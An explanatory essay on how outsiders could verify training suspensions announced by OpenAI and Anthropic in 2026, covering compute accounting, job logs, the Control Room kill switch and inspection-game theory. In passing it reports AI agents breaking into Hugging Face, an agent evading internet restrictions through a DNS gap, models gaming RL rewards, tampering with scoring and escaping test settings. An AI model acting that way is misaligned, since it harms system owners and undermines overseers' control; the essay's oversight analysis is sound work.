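# Verifying a suspension of frontier AI training when the developer holds the evidence

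## What a training suspension claims, and who holds the evidence

A training suspension is a company's stated, temporary halt to some defined part of the work of making its AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, announced several in 2026, usually calling them pauses. Most followed incidents in which their models had accessed computer systems without permission. The two companies hold almost all the evidence that could confirm these announcements. A verifier, which is any outside party checking the claim (a regulator, a court, an evaluator, a rival company or another state), has to establish exactly what the developer claimed and then find out who holds the records that could confirm it.

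### How a developer trains a model

Frontier training, the training of a developer's most capable models, runs on clusters, which are sets of AI chips, often many thousands, wired together so they can work on one job. Each job, such as a training run, a round of safety tests or the service that answers customers, is called a workload. A program called a job scheduler assigns chips to workloads and logs what ran where. Usage is measured in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.

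In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data, and picks up its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. In reinforcement learning (RL) training, which comes later, the model attempts tasks in a prepared setting called an environment. A grader, often another program, scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

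Inference means running a model to produce output without changing it. Developers use inference to serve customers and to run safety tests. It is also a good part of RL training, because the model has to produce attempts before a grader can score them. A cluster running inference may be serving customers or carrying out an RL run, and the two can look alike from outside.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so that engineers can return to an earlier state. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company saw signs that one of its models was learning to game its scores in RL training. The company discarded three days of work and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behavior began. In a suspension, the developer can likewise stop the run, keep the last checkpoint, and resume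 from it whenever it chooses.

### Five claims in one sentence

"We have suspended training" bundles together five claims, and good evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

1. Scope: which training the suspension covers.
2. Start: when it began.
3. Halt: that the covered work did stop.
4. No displacement: that the work did not move to other machines or continue under another name.
5. Restart: when the work resumed, and on what condition.

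News coverage can make a suspension seem broader than it was. The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) suggests that all training stopped, but the article's first sentence refers to "some aspects of AI training". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a still narrower pause, in RL training on "our latest models intended for deployment", which leaves out pretraining, older models and any model meant only for internal research. A narrow suspension isn't improper, but a verifier who hasn't established its exact scope will find plenty of training on the cluster and be unable to tell whether it breaks the promise.

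A claim of suspension needs a start date, because without one nobody can check the claim against a log. OpenAI's text gives the suspension's length, two weeks, but no calendar dates.

The evidence for a halt depends on whether the run had already started. When a run in progress stops, the scheduler's log shows the job ending and the series of checkpoints breaks off, but a run that never began leaves no such records. Anthropic put off pretraining its next flagship model from November 2026 to January, as UA.News reported, so verifying the delay meant confirming the absence of a run. A developer could also claim to have postponed a run that it was not ready to start, and the cluster's records would look the same as if it had been ready.

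Displacement is the hardest of the five to rule out. The developer could move the work to rented chips, or its engineers could relabel it, even in good faith. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that smaller-scale internal research would continue during the delay and offset some of it. So far, the developer decides where permitted small research ends and the postponed project begins. To rule out displacement, a verifier needs to know about everything else the developer ran.

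Developers seldom restart all their training at once. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company went through its workloads one at a time, restarting a large RL run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The stated condition for restarting was that new safety and security requirements were in place. An outsider with the right log could check the restart date, but could check whether the condition was met only if the developer had written down the requirements beforehand, in terms that someone else can apply.

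### Who holds the traces

Training is a large industrial activity and leaves many traces. Few of them are public.

| Trace | What it records | Who holds it | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | Which workload ran on which chips, and when | Developer | Start, halt, restart |
| Checkpoints | The state of the model at each save | Developer | Halt, restart |
| Code changes | Who altered the training code, and when | Developer | Scope, displacement |
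| Staff messages and meeting notes | What managers ordered and what staff did | Developer | All five |
| Cloud invoices | Chip-hours rented | Cloud supplier and developer | Displacement |
| Chip telemetry | How hard the chips worked, and how much data moved between them | Whoever runs the machines: developer or cloud supplier | Halt, displacement |
| Electricity use | The total draw of a site over time | Power supplier and site operator | Halt, weakly |
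| Outward signs, such as buildings, cooling plant and newly released models | That a site exists; what a published model can do | Nobody in particular | Displacement, weakly |

The developer holds the records that could settle a claim, and the evidence held by others is less detailed. A scheduler log can tie a named run to specific chips at a given minute. A power company's meter measures only the consumption of a whole site, which may draw much the same current if it switches from training to serving customers.

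OpenAI has built a nearly ideal record of its research jobs. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian-language report, describes a central service that gives every job its own identifier. The software running a model must get permission from this service before the model produces output, and the service denies it if staff have stopped the job. A log of those requests would do much to show when a suspended job stopped producing output, but OpenAI holds the log. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system, which is the right thing to look for, but here too it is checking itself.

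*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes that developers keep auditable records (meeting notes, code changes, compute workloads) and hand over selected ones when an inspector asks. Scher considers this easier to introduce than stationing auditors inside the company, but weaker as evidence. He also suggests comparing the records with information the developer cannot keep private, such as its product releases.

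A developer that trains on rented machines leaves invoices and telemetry with a separate company that keeps its own accounts. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that a cloud provider might notice a violation on its hardware sooner than an international inspector would. If a developer owns its data centres, the power company may be the only outside supplier with a continuous record.

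### Correct and complete

In the theory of inspection, a declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. Much of the argument about suspensions depends on these two terms.

A hypothetical developer with one cluster of 1,000 chips says it suspended all RL training for fourteen days. In that time the cluster can deliver 1,000 × 24 × 14 = 336,000 chip-hours. The developer lists 200,000 chip-hours of customer service and 100,000 of safety tests. The verifier confirms that both entries are true, but they leave 36,000 chip-hours unexplained. The list is complete only if the chips were idle for those hours. They could instead have run RL training, in which case the suspension did not happen even though both entries are true.

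One good record can support a positive claim, such as "we ran this test on 3 August", but no single record can show that no RL training ran. The verifier can establish that only by listing everything that did run and showing that no computing capacity is left over. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for tamper-resistant monitoring hardware, sets out this procedure, known as compute accounting. The developer proves what each of its workloads was and that none of them contributed to the forbidden run. It then shows that the workloads and idle chips together account for the full capacity of its data centres, with the proposed hardware confirming that the idle chips were idle. According to Baker and colleagues, the accounting tracks chips because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little physical space that a search for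 them would have to be far more intrusive.

Most verifiers do not need to account for every chip-hour. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) settle for showing that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few to carry out a violation. The threshold depends on what the developer promised. The missing 36,000 chip-hours equal about 107 chips running continuously for the fortnight. That is far too little for frontier pretraining, which takes thousands of chips for months, but it is ample for research. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Barnett, which found that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed less than the equivalent of eight high-end Nvidia chips to develop. The same gap is therefore harmless if the developer promised to pause its largest run, but serious if it promised to stop all RL training.

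Subtraction also works only on clusters that the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues therefore split the verifier's task into confirming that the declared workloads are what the developer says they are, that the declared clusters ran no other sizeable workloads, and that there are no undeclared clusters. A developer intent on hiding something will target the weakest of these checks, so the arrangement is about as strong as that check.

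Nuclear inspectors arrived at nearly the same division after failing to detect Iraq's clandestine weapons programme, which was discovered in the early 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. Richard Hooper, who managed the reform of its inspection system in the 1990s, wrote in the IAEA's *Bulletin* (2003) that the older system had proved reliable for material that states declared. It had little capacity to find what they left out, and inspectors generally assumed that a state's first report was complete. For states under full inspection, the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) now lists separate aims of detecting the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere in the state. It states that absolute assurance is impossible and sets credible assurance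 as the goal instead.

Hooper adds that nobody can deal effectively with completeness unless the inspected state cooperates closely. The same applies to AI companies, which is awkward because the company under suspicion has to supply most of the proof.

A developer's list may be incomplete by mistake. Scher describes established developers as generally law-abiding, and a company like that may be less likely to lie than to not know everything its clusters are doing. Anthropic wrote that by spring 2026 it was producing RL environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which the company tries hard to avoid. Staff may miss a job and sincerely report that all the covered work has stopped.

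### Evaluating a model is a different task

When a developer invites outsiders in, it is usually to evaluate what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. These evaluations are valuable, but they are separate from checking a suspension of training.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four outside assessors show the difference between evaluating a model and verifying that training has stopped. The newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess. They concern subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer. They cover whether training rewarded subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether models have tried it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo could assess all of this thoroughly while OpenAI continued, in another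 building, training that it had declared suspended. Having one checkpoint to evaluate does not rule out the existence of a later one. Baker and colleagues make the more general point that someone could have a perfect set of tests and still not know about hidden models that should be tested.

Tests can still give a hint, because if a developer's models grow more capable during a halt, some input to their development must have improved. Scher concludes that measured performance can show a need to investigate further but cannot be definitive, partly because researchers cannot yet predict well how training inputs affect what a model can do, and partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The method also needs access to the newest model, which a developer hiding its work would withhold.

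ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the staff responsible. A verifier of a suspension would want most of the same things, plus the scheduler logs and a count of the chips. But OpenAI grants access according to "what each evaluation needs", and none of the assessments it has described is meant to establish whether a training run stopped.

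## The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic: what outsiders could check

Between 18 August and late September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their main training pauses of the year. Both companies described the incidents behind the pauses at length but covered the pauses themselves in a few sentences. The table reconstructs four of the pauses. Where a company gave no date, the table gives the limits implied by other dates on record.

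| | OpenAI: two-week RL pause | OpenAI: largest RL run | OpenAI: September pause | Anthropic: RL environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated scope | RL training "on our latest models intended for deployment" | "Our largest planned frontier RL run" | "All other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its "most capable models" | "Higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models" |
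| What the wording left running | Pretraining, older models, models for research only | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Work on less capable models; on one reading, training without tools | Lower-risk environments, pretraining |
| Start | No date given; by 4 August | No date given; by 18 August | Between 20 and 26 September | No date given; apparently late July or early August |
| End | No date given; by 18 August | 28 August | 1 October | No date given; after "several weeks", and only in part |
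| Disclosed | 18 August | 18 August; restart in September | By 26 September; restart on 23 October | 31 August |
| Evidence offered | Company statement | Company statement | Report on the incident; later, a software flaw found in testing | Company statement |
| Outside check of the halt | None described | None described | None described | None described |

OpenAI disclosed the two-week RL pause after it had ended, and Anthropic had restarted most of its RL training before it disclosed anything. In three of the four cases, an inspector with immediate access could still have examined some halted work: the largest RL run, for ten days after 18 August; the September pause, for about five days; and the high-risk environments that Anthropic had not yet reinstated on 31 August. The inspector would have had only records of everything else.

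### OpenAI's overlapping pauses in the summer

OpenAI halted several kinds of work over the summer, and the halts overlapped. On 20 July, it disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had cut off internal access to a model trained for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that existing tests missed, and OpenAI had already restored limited access by the time of the disclosure. That same month, some of OpenAI's agents (models acting on their own through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI responded by stopping frontier inference on its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then brought workloads back one by one.

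On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities. It then paused any Astra work that fell short of new security rules. OpenAI did not make clear exactly where the two-week RL pause and the hold on the largest RL run fit in this sequence. RL training depends on inference, so the July halt to inference would have stopped any RL run in which the model executed code. The two-week pause may have been that same stoppage or a separate, later decision. In its August post, OpenAI mentioned the July halt and the two-week pause without connecting them.

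The start date is also vague. OpenAI did not reply when Reuters asked when the slowdown began, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* in Business Standard. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it began by 4 August. *Path to Astra* places it "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", so it began in July at the earliest. If the pause directly followed the incident, RL training may have resumed well before the public heard of any pause. A reply to Reuters would at least have established what the company was claiming.

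One public sign came before the 18 August announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), members of OpenAI's technical staff said at the Black Hat security conference in the first week of August that the company was slowing down testing while it upgraded its security. This is stronger evidence than the same remark would have been after the announcement, because the staff were not repeating a published line. But the remark was about testing, and a company can slow its tests without stopping RL training.

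OpenAI also gave two descriptions of the large RL run that don't quite fit together. In August it called the run the "largest planned" one, which suggests that it had yet to begin. In *Path to Astra* the company wrote that it had "restarted" a run "that was previously paused", which suggests that the run was already in progress. If the run had begun before the pause, an auditor would look for a gap in the checkpoints that ends on 28 August. If it had not, the best available evidence would be a project plan, written before the pause, that gives an earlier start date.

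OpenAI's condition for going ahead with the run was "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behave as intended. The August post doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough, and the company went ahead ten days later. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, would probably not object to a pause of only ten days. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that she called the pause a positive sign and argued that pacing is about companies taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, with no fixed delay. That seems right for safety, but a verifier then needs a published bar to check against, and OpenAI described its new security requirements only in general terms, such as "stronger isolation" for code written by models.

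News reports added some confusion. Reuters described the two-week pause as a pause in "model testing" and also reported that OpenAI had paused training on Astra. According to OpenAI's post, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, but some Astra training and evaluations met the new rules and continued. Someone who relied on the Reuters report and then found Astra training on the cluster in mid-August would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had broken its word.

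### The September pause

OpenAI's next pause was broader, and its dates are better known. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026) quotes the company's report on the incident that led to it. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would not resume training that model. It "subsequently" decided to pause other work on its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported the wider pause by 26 September, and OpenAI dates the restart to 1 October, so the wider pause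 lasted between five and eleven days.

KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, links the pause to a different set of events. The trigger matters because OpenAI tied the restart to it. The pause was to last until the company had "validated that the gap is resolved" and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses).

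OpenAI's description of what it paused can be read in two ways. It paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its "most capable models". If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, then all training of those models stopped, including pretraining. If it applies to the whole list, training without tools could continue, including pretraining. Business Standard took the first reading in its opening sentence, and that may well be what OpenAI meant. A verifier would also need to know which models count as "most capable". OpenAI had set a clearer threshold in August, when it required monitoring of tool-using RL training and evaluations for every model "of Sol capability or higher", a reference to one of its existing models.

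The stopped run shows how a halt can go wrong. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were then confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had described a rule for its most serious alerts, under which staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Fortune (2026), comparing the two companies on 2 September, had called this an automatic pause, but OpenAI's own text makes staff responsible for pausing.

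The failure of an expected stop in a run that staff were already reviewing matters more than the two and a half hours, which make little difference to a week-long suspension. When a suspension covers many runs, an order from management is therefore weak evidence that all of them stopped. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent such an unflattering detail, which makes its account of the incident more believable. Its account of the wider pause contains no comparable detail. The report, as Business Standard relays it, describes how the agent lengthened its script's waiting time from 6 to 19 seconds and then sent 18 more questions to the chatbot, but it does not give the number of runs that OpenAI paused afterwards.

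On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed training on 1 October, 22 days earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Anyone relying only on the September report and the October announcement would have believed for those 22 days that the suspension was still in force, while OpenAI was training its most capable models again. Mistaking resumed training for a continuing suspension is the outsider's error that verification most needs to prevent.

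The September pause left one piece of evidence outside the company. To test its repaired defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It reported that the agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw, so outsiders can confirm that it exists. This supports the claim that OpenAI did the red-teaming it had promised, but it is not evidence of whether training had stopped in the meantime.

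If the red-teaming agents ran on OpenAI's most capable models, the tests were themselves inference with tool use, which the pause was supposed to cover. OpenAI may have exempted security tests, which would be sensible, or used weaker models. But an inspector who found those jobs in a log would have needed a written exemption to know they were legitimate.

Outsiders had not confirmed that OpenAI's defences were sound either. On 22 October two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

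### Anthropic's pause of RL environments

Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused "higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models" for several weeks. Because it trains on a mix of environments, it could have removed the higher-risk ones and continued a run on the others. The scheduler's log would then show one uninterrupted job, with no gap between checkpoints. To confirm the pause, a verifier would need a record of which environments the run used each day. Anthropic did not say how many environments it had paused, what share of its RL training they made up, or how it distinguished higher from lower risk.

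The dates are also inexact. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) places the pause after the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic listed the pause among changes it had made "over the past month". By 31 August "the majority of RL" had resumed, which could mean 51 per cent or 99 per cent. Some environments were still off pending manual review by staff, and others pending a new version of a classifier that flags a model's attempts to escape its test setting. The pause therefore has no single end date, and a verifier would need a list of environments with a date for each.

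Anthropic also paused its external cyber evaluations, in which other organisations test how well unreleased models can attack computer systems. Outsiders could partly confirm this pause without asking the company, because each of those organisations knows whether its own tests stopped. Anthropic's internal cyber evaluations also stopped, for a shorter time, but no outsider could have noticed.

The same post disclosed that four months earlier, in April, Anthropic had stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month to rebuild the software behind them. Freezing changes is not the same as halting training, and Anthropic did not claim to have halted it. Staff flagged over 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated those only once they were fixed. An outsider asking in May whether Anthropic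 was slowing any part of its training would have found no announcement to check.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. This should have led to fewer product releases, which anyone can check. This halt had the most visible effects, but it didn't involve training. The company's later postponement of pretraining for its next flagship was less visible, but it came with dates, so outsiders know when to look.

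### The companies' reasons

OpenAI gave several reasons for its August pause. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that model progress was "now extremely rapid" and that the company needed to meet the right standards for alignment, security and monitoring, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), chief scientist Jakob Pachocki spoke of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August. In *Path to Astra*, however, OpenAI presented the two-week pause as following the Hugging Face incident.

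Fortune also reported that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model once it reached the Critical level. This would be the most useful reason for a verifier, because OpenAI had written the rule down beforehand. It fits the Astra restrictions of 7 August, but fits the two-week RL pause less well because that pause began by 4 August, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra. Early evidence about Astra may still have influenced the decision to pause RL.

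A sceptic could argue that the pause was simply downtime, since engineers have to rebuild systems after a serious security failure and some training cannot run while they do it. OpenAI's account is compatible with this, since it wrote that the new standards had required substantial engineering work and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety, which sounds more like a choice. Probably both were involved. The scheduler's logs would look the same either way, so outsiders could not determine why training stopped from evidence that it did.

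OpenAI also stood to gain from the announcement. According to Fortune, it presented the two-week pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development", a phrase that echoed a public letter from leading safety experts. However, by the company's own estimate, its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference being monitored. A company interested only in good publicity would be unlikely to commit that much computing power, but outsiders cannot check the estimate.

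Anthropic paused for a more specific reason. It believed that flawed training environments contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour in its models, and it tested this by training a model on 80 real RL environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test setting and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own scoring. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. If the result holds up, it is a good reason to pause training on risky environments, but Anthropic offered much weaker evidence that it had actually done so.

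Anthropic may not have thought that it owed anyone evidence of the second kind. It distinguished pacing within a company, which it described as a series of decisions to put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the industry, which would need coordination with governments. It wrote that only industry-wide pacing "should be legible and verifiable", and it counted its own pauses as internal. The distinction is reasonable, and Anthropic did not claim that anyone had verified its pauses. But rivals and governments were already treating the two companies' pauses as signs of what each would do, and a rival that slows down in response to an internal pause is trusting that the pause is real.

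OpenAI explained its disclosure by writing that it is "important to be transparent about how our approach is changing". Anthropic published its changes while it was still investigating its incidents. It planned an independent review of the incidents with METR, but that review has no stated role in confirming the pause. Neither company explained why it left out start dates and lists of runs. A plausible reason is that a rival could learn something about a training schedule from these details, but a confidential disclosure to an outside auditor would have avoided that problem.

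### A suspension that customers could see

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, a model it had just released, on the orders of the United States government. University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the White House sent the company an export control directive. According to Aragon Research's *OpenAI Limits Next-Gen Model Release*, the directive concerned access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic took the model offline for all users. Access had returned by the end of August, when Anthropic was again writing about customers who used Fable 5.

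Almost everything that was unclear about the training pauses was clear in the Fable 5 halt, and customers could check it without Anthropic's cooperation. They could confirm the halt by sending a request and getting no answer. The times of the last successful request before the halt and the first one after it showed when the halt started and ended. Customers in different countries could compare results to determine its scope. They could also check to some extent for displacement, by looking for the same model under another name or through a reseller.

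Customers could do all this because they used the service and noticed when it disappeared, but a training run has no outside users. The Fable 5 suspension also concerned only access, so Anthropic could have kept running the model internally, or training its successor, and no customer could have told. An outsider needs a record of individual requests succeeding and failing to have equally good evidence about training.

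### Control Room

Control Room, OpenAI's central permission service for research jobs, could produce such a record. OpenAI announced it on 9 November in a post on X, which Infostart reproduced in *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026). The system connects "every research inference workload" at the company, including the attempts that models make during RL training, and lets staff or monitoring software stop any of them.

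According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), a monitor stops a job by sending Control Room a termination request with the job's identifier. Control Room then records the job as terminated and denies its later requests for model output. This takes up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

OpenAI put the control in the inference engines, the software that runs the models, because they are fewer and more uniform than research jobs. Research code is scattered across many teams and changes constantly, so a stop mechanism inside each job would be unreliable. If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse all requests. The Insider reported that this rule already applied to research on frontier models and would extend to the rest within days.

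The resulting log could be very good evidence of a pause in RL training. OpenAI could list the jobs the pause covered, when it terminated each one, and when it authorised a replacement. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job's underlying process may keep running after the job loses permission. An RL job in that state could presumably finish learning from the attempts it had already collected, but it would then run out of material because the model could make no new ones.

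As OpenAI describes Control Room, its log would not show whether a pretraining run had stopped or was continuing at full speed. In pretraining the model learns from existing text, so the training program does not need to request output from an inference engine. The log could also miss an RL job. Raj notes that OpenAI serves its customers from separate infrastructure with its own means of taking models down, so an RL job that drew its attempts from there might never appear in Control Room.

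The identifier shows which job made a request, but somebody still has to establish what the job was for. OpenAI's safety cases could help. These are written arguments that work is safe to run, and any research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved one. An auditor could compare the safety cases with the terminated jobs and ask about any RL job that continued.

OpenAI runs Control Room itself and could alter its records. CIOL reports that the company has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system to stop a job. Control Room also came too late to provide evidence about the 2026 pauses, unless an earlier version was already keeping records at the time. For the next pause, OpenAI could publish how many jobs it terminated and when, and how many it later reauthorised. Outsiders would still have to trust OpenAI's figures, but an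 employee or auditor who knew that one was false could identify it.

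## What can be inferred from evidence that one party controls

OpenAI can publish figures from Control Room or withhold them, and outsiders can learn something from either choice. Economists have studied when a party's silence should count against it, and arms-control theorists have studied how often an inspector must check a party that would like to cheat. With these results and elementary statistics, outsiders can estimate roughly how much they can infer from evidence the developer controls.

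### Silence from a party known to hold the evidence

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples, and that the seller knows how many. The seller may say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. Buyers can infer that a seller who says "at least six" has exactly six, since with seven he would have said seven and charged more, and that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

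A training pause can work the same way. Suppose a developer promised to halt training for 14 days and holds a log of how many days it stopped. If outsiders assume that a silent developer stopped for seven days, the average, a developer whose log shows eight or more will publish it. Outsiders will then assume that a silent developer stopped for zero to seven days, or 3.5 on average, so a developer with four or more will publish too. The average falls to 1.5 and then to 0.5, until only a developer that never stopped has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling.

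Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything that matters to the purchase.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to absorb only a few data points. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the least favourable one shown. A regulator with a week to review thousands of job records is in much the same position, so it should choose which records to read itself.

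The argument depends on strong assumptions about what buyers can verify. Grossman's buyers can check every statement at no cost. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can, in effect, verify the salesman's claim that "I have reported everything I know". In a training suspension, the developer would be claiming that its evidence is complete, which is the hardest thing for a verifier to establish. Milgrom suggests a model in which nobody can verify how much data the salesman has, but he does not pursue it.

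### Records that may not exist

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Later researchers took from his work the explanation that investors can't tell whether a manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

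A small calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a verifier puts the chance that a developer broke its pause at 10 per cent, and the chance that a full log exists at *p*. A developer with a clean log publishes it. A developer with an incriminating log stays silent, and so does one with no log. The chance of a published clean log is therefore 0.9*p*, and every developer that broke its pause is among the silent ones, so

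chance of a breach, given silence = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9*p*).

If the log certainly exists, the developer's silence proves a breach. Silence raises the chance of a breach to 53 per cent if the verifier is 90 per cent sure that the log exists, but only to 18 per cent if the verifier is 50 per cent sure. A developer that expects to have something to hide therefore gains from keeping poor records, or from leaving outsiders unsure what records it keeps.

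Requiring developers to keep particular records removes much of the advantage they get from controlling the evidence. Courts have rules about when to hold missing evidence against the party that should have kept it. A public announcement can also help. OpenAI has publicly described Control Room, so if it pauses RL training in the future, it would struggle to claim that it had no list of the jobs it stopped.

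A firm may also stay silent for commercial reasons. Dye set aside what he called proprietary information, which could affect a firm's future earnings if disclosed, because firms have an obvious reason to withhold it. OpenAI must know roughly when its two-week pause began, but that date may be proprietary. If OpenAI refused to give the date even in confidence, the refusal would be considerably stronger evidence against it than its failure to answer Reuters, which was asking in order to publish.

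Grossman also considered sellers who cannot prove the quality of their goods but can offer a warranty against breakdowns that the buyer would notice. A seller who offers less than full cover reveals that he expects claims. A developer could similarly post a bond that it would forfeit if evidence of a breach emerged. But a secret training run may never be discovered, whereas a car's owner notices when it breaks down. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent, a violator with a $1 billion bond would lose $20 million on average, which some developers might consider worth paying.

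### How often an inspector has to look

A verifier with the right to inspect does not have to rely on what the developer chooses to show, but inspections are expensive and the developer can plan around them. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events from a longer series, such as earth tremors that might be nuclear tests. The memorandum, written for the RAND Corporation, began a long line of work on inspection games.

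The simplest such game lasts one week. The developer either keeps to its pause or trains in secret, and the verifier either inspects or stays away. Neither knows the other's choice in advance, and an inspection always catches secret training. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

| | Developer complies | Developer trains secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects | Verifier −1, developer 0 | Verifier −3, developer −4 |
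| Verifier stays away | Verifier 0, developer 0 | Verifier −12, developer +4 |

The verifier loses 1 for each inspection. It loses 2 more if it catches a breach, because the arrangement has failed, and 12 if it misses one. The developer gains 4 by cheating undetected and loses 4 if caught.

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the verifier always inspects, the developer complies, and the verifier would then rather save the cost of inspecting. If the verifier never inspects, the developer cheats. Both therefore have to choose at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. In equilibrium, each side's probabilities leave the other with nothing to gain by switching.

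Let *p* be the chance of an inspection. The developer is indifferent between cheating and complying when

−4*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* = 1/2.

Let *q* be the chance of a violation. The verifier is indifferent between inspecting and staying away when

−1(1 − *q*) − 3*q* = −12*q*, so *q* = 1/10.

If the developer's penalty triples from 4 to 12, the first equation gives *p* = 1/4, so the verifier inspects half as often. The second equation doesn't contain the penalty, so the developer still cheats one week in ten, and it now does so undetected in 7.5 per cent of weeks instead of 5 per cent. Lowering the cost of an inspection does reduce cheating. If that cost falls from 1 to 0.5, the developer cheats one week in twenty. Good job records would help here even if the developer keeps them, provided that they reduce the cost of each inspection without making the verifier easier to deceive.

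The odd result about penalties holds only if the verifier is free to change its mind each week. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), which builds on work by Michael Maschler in the 1960s, analyses an inspector who publicly commits to a probability of inspecting and then uses a randomising device that others can check. If the verifier in the example commits to inspecting slightly more than half the time, the developer does best by complying every week, and the verifier's average loss falls from 1.2 to about 0.5. With the tripled penalty, the verifier needs to inspect only slightly more than a quarter of the time, and its loss falls to about 0.25. A heavier penalty therefore does help if the verifier has committed to keep inspecting even when it expects the developer to comply.

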